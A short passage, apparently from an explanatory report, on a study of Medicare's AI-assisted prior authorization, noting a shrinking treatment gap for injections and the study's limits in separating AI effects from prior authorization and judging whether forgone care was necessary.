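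The gap for injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, according to Money Talks News' *Medicare Made Doctors Ask an AI Gatekeeper First*. Part of the early drop may have come from delays that the companies later fixed, or doctors may have learned how to get requests approved. The study can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of prior authorization, because both began at the same time. It also can't show, in Neprash's words, "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". To find out, researchers would have to follow the patients who went without treatment, including those whose doctors never submitted a request.
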